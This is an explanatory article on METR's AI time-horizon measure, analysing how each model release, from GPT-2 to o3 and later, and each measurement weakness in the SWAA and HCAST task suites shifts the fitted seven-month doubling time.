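# Which model releases anchor the fitted slope of AI agent horizon growth

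## What is fitted, and to which releases

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, mostly in software work. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour has a fitted 50% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizons of the leading models since 2019 lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date. The slope of that line gives the horizon's doubling time, widely quoted as about seven months.

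METR researchers Kwa, West and colleagues set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* in March 2025 and later revised the paper to include OpenAI's o3. Forecasts made this way depend far more on the slope than on any single horizon. The paper's example starts from a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's earlier o1 and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

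The slope comes from two fits. A logistic curve fitted to each model's test results gives that model's horizon, and a straight line is then fitted to the horizons against release date.

### From test results to a horizon

The original measurement set, Time Horizon 1.0, has 170 tasks from three suites:

- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and 30 hours.
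- RE-Bench supplies seven research problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours.
- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplies 66 single-step tasks of one to 30 seconds, which METR wrote so that it could measure models from before 2023.

One of the shortest tasks is identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes people about three seconds. Converting a data file from one format to another by working out the rules from examples takes them 56 minutes. Speeding up a financial backtesting tool with custom graphics-processor code takes them eight hours.

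METR got these times by having skilled people do the tasks and taking the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, it had no usable human time and relied on researchers' estimates. In RE-Bench, by contrast, human participants had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, using a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and read the results. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

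For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit the curve

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task, $t$ is the human time for that task, and $h$ and $\beta$ are the two numbers to estimate. When $t$ equals $h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other number, $\beta$, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

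The curve is easier to read as the odds of success, which are $(h/t)^\beta$. In the March 2025 results, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. That fourfold gap corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1 (with natural logarithms), so the odds are about $h/t$. The fitted chance of success is then about two in three on a half-hour task and about one in three on a two-hour task.

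METR groups closely related tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, into families. Each task in a family of $n$ tasks gets the weight $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a family of sixteen counts only four times as much as a lone task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also states that the fit treats each model separately. A new release therefore adds a point to the chart without moving the existing ones. Existing points move only when METR changes the tasks, the runs or the fitting procedure, and it has changed all three.

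Horizons measure how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent runs, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model can also complete some tasks longer than its horizon. In the revised paper, o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes but succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which republishes the figures, mistakenly describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete, but then gives the correct method. The 50% success rate is an average over many tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

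### From horizons to a doubling time

The second fit is an ordinary least-squares regression, the standard way to draw a straight line through points:

$$\log_2 h_i = a + b\,d_i + e_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the horizon of model $i$, $d_i$ is its release date, and $e_i$ is its vertical distance from the line. The regression picks the $a$ and $b$ that make the sum of the squared distances as small as possible. With logarithms to base 2, the fitted slope $b$ is in doublings per unit of time, and

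$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{1}{b}.$$

A doubling time of 207 days, for example, is a slope of 1.76 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

The regression uses the logarithm of the horizon, so a step from two seconds to four counts as much as a step from one hour to two. A model whose horizon is half the line's prediction is one doubling off, whether it came out in 2019 or in 2025. Ordinary least squares also gives each model's squared distance the same weight, however precisely METR has measured the horizon. Kwa and colleagues tried a weighted version and found that the fit was not sensitive to the weighting.

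They chose a straight line on the logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth, because it fits well, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in log horizon that the line accounts for) of at least 0.96. Linear and hyperbolic curves fit poorly. They argue that with so few models, a curve with more parameters would be more likely to overfit than to predict well. The high $R^2$ is weaker evidence than it may sound, because horizons in this series grow more than a thousandfold, and a straight line will account for most of the variation in almost any steady rise of that size.

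METR dates each model by the day its developer first announced it publicly. OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest available models (davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct), which OpenAI advertises as equivalent, and plotted their results at the original models' release dates.

### Which models enter the fit

METR fits the line only to frontier models, meaning those whose measured horizon was the longest yet when they were released. The revised paper covers sixteen models, twelve frontier and four near-frontier.

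The table lists the twelve releases. The horizons are Time Horizon 1.0 values as METR later published them, and the exact dates come from a copy of METR's data in *AI Doubling Rate*, a page of charts and teaching material. The last column gives the gain, in doublings, over the previous record.

| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 2.4 seconds | – |
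| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 36.3 seconds | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.2 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 6 November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 18.7 minutes | 1.0 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 22.0 minutes | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 22 October 2024 | 29.6 minutes | 0.4 |
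| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 41.1 minutes | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 56.1 minutes | 0.4 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 94 minutes (110 in the revised paper) | 0.7 |

The Claude models are from Anthropic and the others are from OpenAI. Most of the values differ a little from those in the paper, and the gap is largest for o3. The paper gives 39 minutes for o1 and 29 minutes for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

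Four models did not match the record horizon when they were released. Three came out in early 2024 and fell below the 8.5-minute record set in November 2023: the January version of GPT-4 (5.4 minutes), Claude 3 Opus (6.4) and the April version of GPT-4 Turbo (6.6). The fourth, o4-mini, was released on the same day as o3 and had a shorter horizon than o3.

The rule keeps cheap and small models from lowering the fitted line, which makes sense if the question is how fast the best available system improves. But a very small difference can decide whether a model is included. GPT-4o is in the fit because its horizon beat the old record by 0.7 minutes. The record also covers only models that METR has tested. METR warns against reading its list as a complete account of the most capable models, and as of May 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or xAI's Grok 4.3.

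The twelve releases are also unevenly spaced. Four span the first four years, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and account for 7.1 of the 11.2 doublings. The other eight came out in the 25 months after GPT-4.

### From 212 days to 196

In March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newest model, Kwa and colleagues first reported a doubling time of 212 days. In the revised paper, with o3 added, the figure is 207 days. By the end of 2025, new METR measurements had brought the frontier set to seventeen models, and the doubling time on the same task set was 196 days.

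The table is enough to check these figures. A least-squares line through its twelve rows gives a doubling time of 207 days, or 212 without the o3 row. After o3, five more models set records under Time Horizon 1.0: Grok 4 (109 minutes), Claude Opus 4.1 (114), GPT-5 (138), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173) and Claude Opus 4.5 (289), the last released in November 2025. Including those five gives a doubling time of 196 days. So the decline from 212 to 196 comes from new releases that lay above the old line, and the small revisions to older horizons contributed almost nothing. Even using 110 minutes rather than 94 for o3 changes the twelve-model figure by only about a day.

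In January 2026 METR replaced the task set with the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and altered 53 others, and the number rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its testing from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Individual models' horizons changed a good deal. GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214.

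METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models that had a Time Horizon 1.0 estimate, and none from before 2023. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold, so METR combined their old values with the new values for later models. The doubling time of the combined series is 196.5 days, compared with 195.8 before. For models from 2023 onward alone, the same change of tasks shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131.

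All of these figures predate a correction to METR's logistic fit. Until March 2026 the fit mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, and so to steepen the trend line. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, in a series that spanned more than twelve doublings by late 2025.

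When METR changed most of the horizons in the full series, the full-series doubling time moved by no more than about half a day, while the doubling time since 2023 fell by more than a month. Only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which all have horizons under a minute, have the same values in both versions of the full series.

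## How much each release can tilt the fitted line

In a least-squares fit, how much a model's horizon affects the slope depends on the model's release date. In METR's full series, a horizon from early 2019 has a large effect, while one from spring 2023 has almost none. This is partly why METR could sharply lower its estimates for GPT-4 and still get nearly the same doubling time.

This section uses the eleven frontier models in the March 2025 paper, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a worked example. With the dates and horizons in *AI Doubling Rate*, their fitted line has a doubling time of 212.2 days. Kwa and colleagues print slightly different horizons for five of the models, which would make it 212.8 days. The shares, leverages and doubling times below are new calculations from METR's published figures, not METR's own results. The decimal places show small differences, but nobody knows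 the horizons that precisely.

### The slope as a weighted sum

Write $y_i = \log_2 h_i$ for the log horizon of model $i$, $d_i$ for its release date and $\bar d$ for the average date. The least-squares slope is then

$$b = \sum_i w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{d_i - \bar d}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_j (d_j - \bar d)^2 .$$

The fitted slope is a weighted sum of the models' log horizons. Each model's weight is its release date minus the average date, divided by $S$, the sum of the squared differences between the release dates and their average. Models released before the average date therefore have negative weights, so a higher horizon for one of them makes the line flatter, while a higher horizon for a later model makes it steeper.

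The weights depend only on the release dates. Those dates play no part in estimating the horizons, as the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, so all the unevenness described here comes from the second of METR's two fits. Nguyen and Fithian also stress that the exponential growth is an empirical finding, which they do not dispute.

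The average release date of the eleven models is 20 May 2023, only 67 days after GPT-4 came out. It falls so late because eight of the models came out in 2023 or later. GPT-2 was released 1,556 days before the average date, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model, 646 days after it.

A second way of writing the same slope shows what those distances do:

$$b = \sum_i s_i\, \frac{y_i - \bar y}{d_i - \bar d}, \qquad s_i = \frac{(d_i - \bar d)^2}{S}.$$

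The fraction is the growth rate along a straight line between model $i$ and the average point (20 May 2023, 4.9 minutes). The fitted slope is a weighted average of these eleven growth rates, and the weight $s_i$ is the model's share of the total squared distance from the average release date. Because the distance is squared, GPT-2's share is almost six times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

GPT-2 has 45% of the spread, and the line from it to the average point doubles every 224 days. GPT-3 has 22%, with a doubling time of 215 days. Together they have two-thirds of the weight in the average, so the result could be far from 212 days only if the growth rates for the other nine models were very different. Some do differ, with doubling times of 142 days for GPT-3.5 and 400 days for GPT-4o, but these models have shares of only 3.5% and 2.4%. GPT-4 is so close to the average date that its own growth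 rate comes out negative, but its share is only 0.1%, so this has no visible effect on the result.

### Leverage and influence

Leverage is the standard measure of how strongly a point can pull a fitted line towards itself. For a straight line through $n$ points it is

$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{n} + s_i .$$

GPT-2's leverage is 0.54, so if its measured horizon doubled, the fitted line at its date would rise by 0.54 of a doubling. Only the $s_i$ part of the leverage tilts the line, since the $1/n$ part is the same for every model and raises the whole line evenly. Leverages in a straight-line fit always add up to 2, so the average here is 0.18. By a common rule of thumb, a point has high leverage if its value is more than twice the average. Only GPT-2 passes that mark, though GPT-3 comes close with 0.31.

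Leverage ignores the horizons, so it cannot show whether a model has in fact moved the slope. Influence does show that. It is the change in the slope when one model is dropped, and there is a formula for it that avoids refitting the line:

$$b_{(-i)} = b - w_i\, \frac{e_i}{1 - \ell_i}.$$

Here $b_{(-i)}$ is the slope without model $i$, and $e_i$ is the model's vertical distance from the line fitted to all eleven models. Dividing $e_i$ by $1 - \ell_i$ removes the model's own effect on the line, giving its vertical distance from the line fitted to the other ten.

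GPT-2 lies 0.38 of a doubling above the eleven-model line. That understates the mismatch, because the line was fitted partly to GPT-2. A line fitted to the other ten models predicts a horizon of 1.3 seconds for GPT-2, and METR measured 2.4 seconds, which is 0.84 of a doubling higher. GPT-2's weight is −0.106 doublings a year for each doubling of its horizon. Dropping GPT-2 therefore raises the slope by 0.106 × 0.84, or 0.09, from 1.72 doublings a year to 1.81, which is a doubling time of 202 days.

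The table gives the results for all eleven models. The distance from the line is in doublings, positive when the model lies above it.

| Model | Days from average date | Share of squared spread | Leverage | Distance from line | Doubling time without it (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −1,556 | 45.3% | 0.54 | +0.38 | 201.8 |
| GPT-3 | −1,087 | 22.1% | 0.31 | +0.06 | 211.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | −431 | 3.5% | 0.13 | −1.00 | 216.5 |
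| GPT-4 | −67 | 0.1% | 0.09 | +0.44 | 212.0 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | +170 | 0.5% | 0.10 | −0.02 | 212.2 |
| GPT-4o | +359 | 2.4% | 0.12 | −0.79 | 209.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +397 | 2.9% | 0.12 | +0.05 | 212.4 |
| o1-preview | +481 | 4.3% | 0.13 | −0.11 | 211.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | +521 | 5.1% | 0.14 | +0.13 | 212.9 |
| o1 | +565 | 6.0% | 0.15 | +0.39 | 214.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +646 | 7.8% | 0.17 | +0.46 | 215.3 |

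Deleting any single release leaves the doubling time between 201 and 217 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute horizon would have to double about 7.5 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. That would take 4.3 years at the full-series rate, 4.1 years at the rate without GPT-2 and 4.4 years at the rate without GPT-3.5.

GPT-2 and GPT-4 lie about equally far above the fitted line, but dropping GPT-2 changes the doubling time by ten days, while dropping GPT-4 changes it by a few hours. GPT-4 was the largest single advance in the series, 3.2 doublings over GPT-3.5. An advance of that size in the middle of the period raises the line's average level, but its effect on the slope depends on the models on either side.

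### Why the oldest models change so little

A model has much influence on the slope only if its release date is far from the average and it fits the line poorly. GPT-3 has the second-highest leverage of the eleven models, but it is within a tenth of a doubling of the line through the other ten, so dropping it changes the doubling time by less than a day. GPT-3.5 has the worst fit in the series but only modest leverage. METR measured its horizon at 36 seconds, while the line through the other ten models predicts about 80. If GPT-2 had missed by as much, its effect on the slope would have been 3.6 times that of GPT-3.5, because its release date is 3.6 times as far from the average.

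The close fit of the two oldest models is not just a product of their own pull. A line through only the eight models from GPT-4 onwards, which draws on nothing earlier than March 2023, has a doubling time of 209.5 days. Extended backwards, it gives these horizons for the three earlier models:

| Model | Horizon projected from the eight later models | Horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.8 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
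| GPT-3 | 8.4 seconds | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 74 seconds | 36 seconds |

That is a good result for a projection that extends four years back from less than two years of data. It supports a single steady growth rate over the whole period, if the early measurements are sound.

Some of the agreement is probably luck, though. If GPT-4's horizon were half of what METR measured, the same projection would put GPT-2 at about 0.3 seconds, one-seventh of the measured value. Eight models released within two years cannot determine the slope precisely enough to predict a 2019 horizon to within about a third of a doubling, even though this projection came close to that.

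### Dropping several models at once

Deleting one model at a time can hide the slope's dependence on two or more models together. If two neighbouring models pull the fitted line toward the same slope, removing either one changes the slope little because the other still has a similar effect.

GPT-3's effect on the slope depends on whether GPT-2 is included. Dropping GPT-3 from the full series changes the doubling time from 212 days to 211, but dropping it after GPT-2 has been removed changes the doubling time from 202 days to 181. At 181 days per doubling, the 7.5 doublings needed to reach a working month would take 3.7 years instead of 4.3.

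The next table covers every combination of two or more of the three pre-2023 models. The last column shows which model has the largest share of the remaining squared spread.

| Models dropped | Doubling time (days) | Largest remaining share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 212.2 | GPT-2, 45% |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 180.7 | GPT-3.5, 54% |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 | 211.7 | GPT-3, 74% |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 218.7 | GPT-2, 80% |
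| GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 209.5 | GPT-4, 54% |

The 181-day line is steep because of GPT-3.5, which lies one doubling below the line through the eight later models. A low point at the early end tilts a line upwards. Dropping GPT-3.5 along with the two oldest models brings the figure back to 209.5 days, as the last row shows, which suggests that the two oldest models were not masking a faster trend among the later ones.

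GPT-3.5 has little effect on the fitted slope when the series includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. It accounts for 3.5% of the spread in release dates and adds only 0.03 doublings a year. Without those two older models, GPT-3.5 is the earliest release and accounts for more than half of the remaining spread. It then adds 0.28 doublings a year, even though its own horizon and date are unchanged.

Eleven models make 55 pairs, and dropping any of the other 54 leaves the doubling time between 199 and 219 days. Dropping GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives the 219, and dropping the two newest models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has nearly the same effect. All of these figures, including the 181, lie within the 95% interval of 166 to 240 days that Kwa and colleagues give for the revised fit with o3. But that interval measures uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from chance in the runs, not from the choice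 of models.

Although the doubling times of 209.5 and 212.2 days nearly match, the three oldest models are not redundant. Without them, the squared spread of the release dates falls to 7% of its full value, and errors in the remaining horizons matter far more. A factor-of-two error in GPT-4's horizon moves the full-series doubling time by about half a day, but it would move the doubling time fitted to the remaining eight models by six weeks or more.

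### When a horizon is off by a factor of two

Deleting a model tests how well it agrees with the others, not how much the slope depends on METR having measured it correctly. The weights $w_i$ are enough to measure that dependence, because doubling a model's horizon adds exactly 1 to its base-2 logarithm and so changes the slope by $w_i$.

A model's estimated horizon could realistically be off by a factor of two. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the interval around GPT-4's original estimate of 5.4 minutes runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, and the interval around Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes runs from 28 to 94.

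| Model | Change in slope if its horizon doubles (doublings a year) | Doubling time with horizon halved (days) | Doubling time with horizon doubled (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.106 | 199.9 | 226.2 |
| GPT-3 | −0.074 | 203.5 | 221.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.029 | 208.7 | 215.9 |
| GPT-4 | −0.005 | 211.7 | 212.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | +0.012 | 213.7 | 210.8 |
| GPT-4o | +0.025 | 215.3 | 209.2 |
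| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.027 | 215.6 | 208.9 |
| o1-preview | +0.033 | 216.4 | 208.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | +0.036 | 216.7 | 207.9 |
| o1 | +0.039 | 217.1 | 207.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.044 | 217.8 | 206.9 |

Raising GPT-2's horizon from 1.2 to 4.8 seconds changes the fitted doubling time by 26 days. Raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 28 to 112 minutes changes it by 11 days. GPT-3 has the second-largest effect, at 18 days, although it looked almost irrelevant in the deletion test. Deleting it had little effect because of the horizon METR happened to measure, and a different measurement would have moved the line noticeably.

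METR's change of task set lowered GPT-4's horizon by 35% and that of the November 2023 version by 57%. Using both new values in the eleven-model fit lengthens the doubling time from 212.2 days to 213.7. Cutting GPT-2's horizon by 35% and GPT-3's by 57% would have shortened it to just under 195 days.

The errors considered so far each affect only one model, but Kwa and colleagues point out that errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated. A task set that is easy for its length raises every model's horizon. Because the weights add up to zero, an error that multiplies all eleven horizons by the same factor doesn't change the slope. They give this correlation as their reason for trusting the slope more than any individual horizon.

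Errors don't cancel out when they affect models on one side of the average release date more than those on the other. The penalty that METR mistakenly left in its logistic fit was this kind of error, because stronger models were mostly released later.

In Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of the newer task set, tasks hardly get more difficult for AI systems as human time rises from 2 minutes to 30, while difficulty climbs steadily on either side of that range. Within the range, a small change in a model's success rate can change its fitted horizon a lot. Six of the eleven models have horizons there, from GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 29.6. Together they have only 15% of the squared spread, and none of them matters much individually. But five of the six came out after the average date, so their weights mostly add up. If all six horizons were twice as long, the doubling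 time would be 198 days, and if all six were half as long, it would be 229, a slightly wider range than the one for GPT-2 alone. Nguyen and Fithian do not find a uniform shift of this kind, and a correction that raised some of the six and lowered others would change the doubling time much less.

A shared error in GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would tilt the fitted line the most. All three have negative weights, two of them the largest in the series, and all three horizons depend almost entirely on the short SWAA tasks. If those tasks had made all three horizons twice as long as they should be, the corrected doubling time would be 189 days. If they had made them half as long, it would be 242 days.

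## GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5: horizons measured in seconds

METR's first trend lines excluded the three oldest models. In exploratory work for the March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues measured nine frontier and near-frontier models from 2023 and 2024, using only HCAST and RE-Bench. The horizon doubled about every six months, or about every three months when they kept only the 2024 models. A one-hour horizon would take 3.7 years to grow to a working month at the slower rate, and less than two years at the faster one. The series covered only two years and five doublings, and its only models from 2023 were two versions of GPT-4. Kwa and colleagues concluded that no extrapolation from it would be robust.

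In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), by abstractapplic, Megan Kinniment, one of the paper's authors, described an even earlier attempt that went worse. METR had fitted a line to the HCAST results of some models released within six months of each other. Extending that line by twelve months gave a 95% interval for the horizon of 30 minutes to two years. Even if a year means twelve working months, that interval spans 13 doublings, more than the whole rise from GPT-2 to o3.

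METR needed a longer series, because the error in a slope shrinks as the release dates spread out. But its existing tasks were too hard for older models. GPT-3 failed all the HCAST tasks, and GPT-3.5 succeeded about 1% of the time. METR's method gives no horizon for a model that fails every task, because the logistic curve keeps fitting better as $h$ shrinks towards zero. METR therefore wrote SWAA, which lowered the shortest human time in its task set from one minute to under two seconds.

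### How METR measured them

SWAA's 66 tasks fall into five families. Three are multiple choice:

- File selection: which file has a certain property, or is the right one to read?
- Alert triage: which team at a company should investigate an alert?
- Request routing: what action does a request call for?

In the other two families, the model fills in a blank, with a single missing word of code in one and the answer to a simple arithmetic problem in the other. In a typical file question, the model picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password, with credentials.txt and main.py among the options. Kwa and colleagues chose steps like these because they also occur inside longer software tasks, unlike the questions in most simple language or maths benchmarks.

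METR wrote 71 tasks without running any model on them, then removed five that more than one person had failed. It developed the prompt on a separate set of practice tasks. These precautions matter because METR already had a trend line from newer models and knew roughly which horizons would fit it. Because the task writers hadn't seen any model's answers, they couldn't adjust the tasks to make GPT-2 fit the trend.

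METR's usual set-up for timing people adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds of overhead, far too much for a task that takes two seconds. For SWAA, METR employees therefore worked in a custom web application. The clock started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. METR collected four attempts at each multiple-choice task, allowing one answer per attempt, and three at each fill-in task, where people could keep trying until they got it right or skipped it. The employees succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%.

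The models' average success rates were as follows, with GPT-4 for comparison:

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | Not run, counted as 0% | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 36.3 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 23% | 5.4 minutes |

GPT-3.5 did about as well on SWAA as METR's staff. Every later model that METR ran on the suite scored at least 97%, so SWAA barely distinguishes them. HCAST is too hard to distinguish GPT-2 from GPT-3. No model has a middling score on both suites. The steady line from 2019 to 2025 therefore joins measurements from two nearly separate tests, linked only by the time people took to complete the tasks.

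### Which way each weakness pushes the slope

Overstating an old model's horizon flattens the fitted line, and understating it steepens the line. Most of the known weaknesses in these three measurements bias the result in a clear direction, though the size of the bias isn't always clear.

GPT-2's context window is too short for METR's scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues assigned it a score of zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task. They thought this reasonable because GPT-3, a far more capable model, scored zero on the same tasks. If GPT-2 could in fact have completed any of them, its horizon would be longer and the fitted line flatter.

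The comparison with GPT-3 is a little weaker than it looks, because some of GPT-3's zeros may reflect trouble with the scaffold's command format rather than with the task. In one example from the paper, GPT-3 failed to use the required format even after a reminder. But the imputed zeros have little effect on GPT-2's curve. With a horizon of 2.4 seconds and a $\beta$ of 1, the curve already predicts only a 4% chance of success on a one-minute task and 0.4% on a ten-minute one. Kwa and colleagues removed the imputed zeros as a check and found a negligible effect on all their results.

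**Guessing.** A model that knows nothing will still get a quarter of four-option questions right. Models of test results often allow for this with an extra number $c$, the chance of a lucky guess:

$$p = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

METR's fit sets $c$ to zero for every task, so it counts lucky guesses as ability. This makes the weakest models' horizons too long and the trend line too flat. Kwa and colleagues say this choice affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3 and doesn't meaningfully change their results.

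If every SWAA task had four options, GPT-2 could score 40% by solving only 20% of the tasks and guessing on the rest, and GPT-3 could score 65% by solving 53%. As a rough estimate, assuming a $\beta$ of 1 and tasks of equal length, this would make GPT-2's horizon 2.7 times too long and GPT-3's 1.6 times. That overstates the problem, because the code and arithmetic tasks have no options to choose from. GPT-2's 40% is also well above the 25% that guessing alone would give, even allowing for a standard error of about six percentage points with 66 tasks.

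METR used davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as stand-ins for the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and plotted them at the original models' release dates. If the stand-ins are better than the originals, their ability appears too early on the chart and the true line is steeper; if they are worse, the true line is flatter. METR can't check which is the case because the originals are no longer available.

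METR aimed the SWAA suite at tasks of 2 to 15 seconds, and the HCAST suite consists mainly of tasks longer than four minutes. GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds falls in the gap between them, where METR has few tasks. METR observed that GPT-3.5 succeeds at nearly all the shorter tasks and almost none of the longer ones. The 36-second figure comes from the shape of the logistic curve across the gap, and the true value could be well above or below it.

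The gap also raises the question of whether task lengths in SWAA and HCAST are comparable. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates at the boundary between the suites, which task length may not fully explain. A SWAA task needs a single answer, while an HCAST task requires the model to run commands and respond to their output. If five-second tasks required the same skills as HCAST tasks, the oldest models would probably do worse on them, and the fitted line would be steeper.

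Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty rises steadily outside the 2-to-30-minute range, which gives some support for putting short and long tasks on one scale. Thomas Kwa, replying to abstractapplic, thought it unlikely that another benchmark would give GPT-2 and GPT-3 horizons that differed by roughly a factor of ten. He acknowledged that Claude had written many of the SWAA tasks. Questions written by one language model may be easier for others than questions written by people, which would make the early horizons too long.

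Unlike SWAA times, HCAST times include the time people spent reading general instructions. Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This inflates the times for short HCAST tasks relative to SWAA tasks, which makes the fitted line too steep.

Removing the overhead from HCAST by halving the three horizons between 5 and 10 minutes lengthens the doubling time from 212 days to 216. Adding ten seconds of overhead to every SWAA task instead would make GPT-2's horizon about 12 seconds and lengthen the doubling time to about 265 days. Removing the overhead makes more sense, since reading general instructions is not part of a task's difficulty.

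SWAA's human times also came from METR employees, while HCAST's came from outside contractors. If the employees were faster than the contractors would have been, SWAA's times are too short, and the line is again too steep. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several ways of handling the uncertainty in human times, and none changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But it could not test whether stronger people had worked on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look too short and the line too flat. METR's 2026 study of noise in task times treated the SWAA times as exact because they made almost no difference to the recent horizons it examined. Random timing errors on single tasks should mostly average out over SWAA's 66 tasks, but an error shared by the whole suite would not.

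The table applies several of these errors to the eleven-model fit. The doubling times are new calculations, not METR's results.

| Change to the early horizons | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|
| None | 212 |
| Correct for guessing, as if every SWAA task had four options | 189 |
| Halve GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, as if the stand-ins had twice the originals' horizons | 200 |
| Set GPT-3.5 to 15 seconds | 208 |
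| Set GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes | 223 |
| Make GPT-2 and GPT-3 ten times shorter | 157 |
| Make GPT-2 and GPT-3 ten times longer | 326 |

GPT-3.5 has the least certain horizon of the three, but because it has modest leverage on the fit, it can change the doubling time by only about two weeks. The position of SWAA relative to HCAST matters far more, because the doubling time stays near seven months only if the two suites agree to within about a factor of two. Kwa argues that a tenfold difference is unlikely, but this is a judgement that no experiment has tested.

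### Whether the three models belong in the fit

A critique of METR's longer tasks by abstractapplic, who had contributed one task to HCAST, ended up showing how much the fit depends on the old models. Abstractapplic had several complaints about how METR rated task lengths. People could give up on a task, and METR averaged only the successful attempts, which probably makes hard tasks look too short. Nobody completed abstractapplic's own task under METR's timing conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester. Abstractapplic had recruited the playtester, and both earned more if the number was higher. METR rated the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

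After reproducing METR's main result, abstractapplic removed the tasks with estimated times and found that almost nothing changed. Then abstractapplic kept only the HCAST tasks that METR had never made public, in case models had seen the others in training. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had not succeeded at any of these tasks, so they dropped out of the fit. The projected date for month-long tasks moved from before 2030 to mid-2039.

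Kinniment suggested that the filter had caused most of the delay by removing every task shorter than a minute. When abstractapplic put SWAA and the three old models back, the date returned to mid-2030, about half a year later than with the full task set. The corrected version also used a working month instead of a calendar month, which made little difference.

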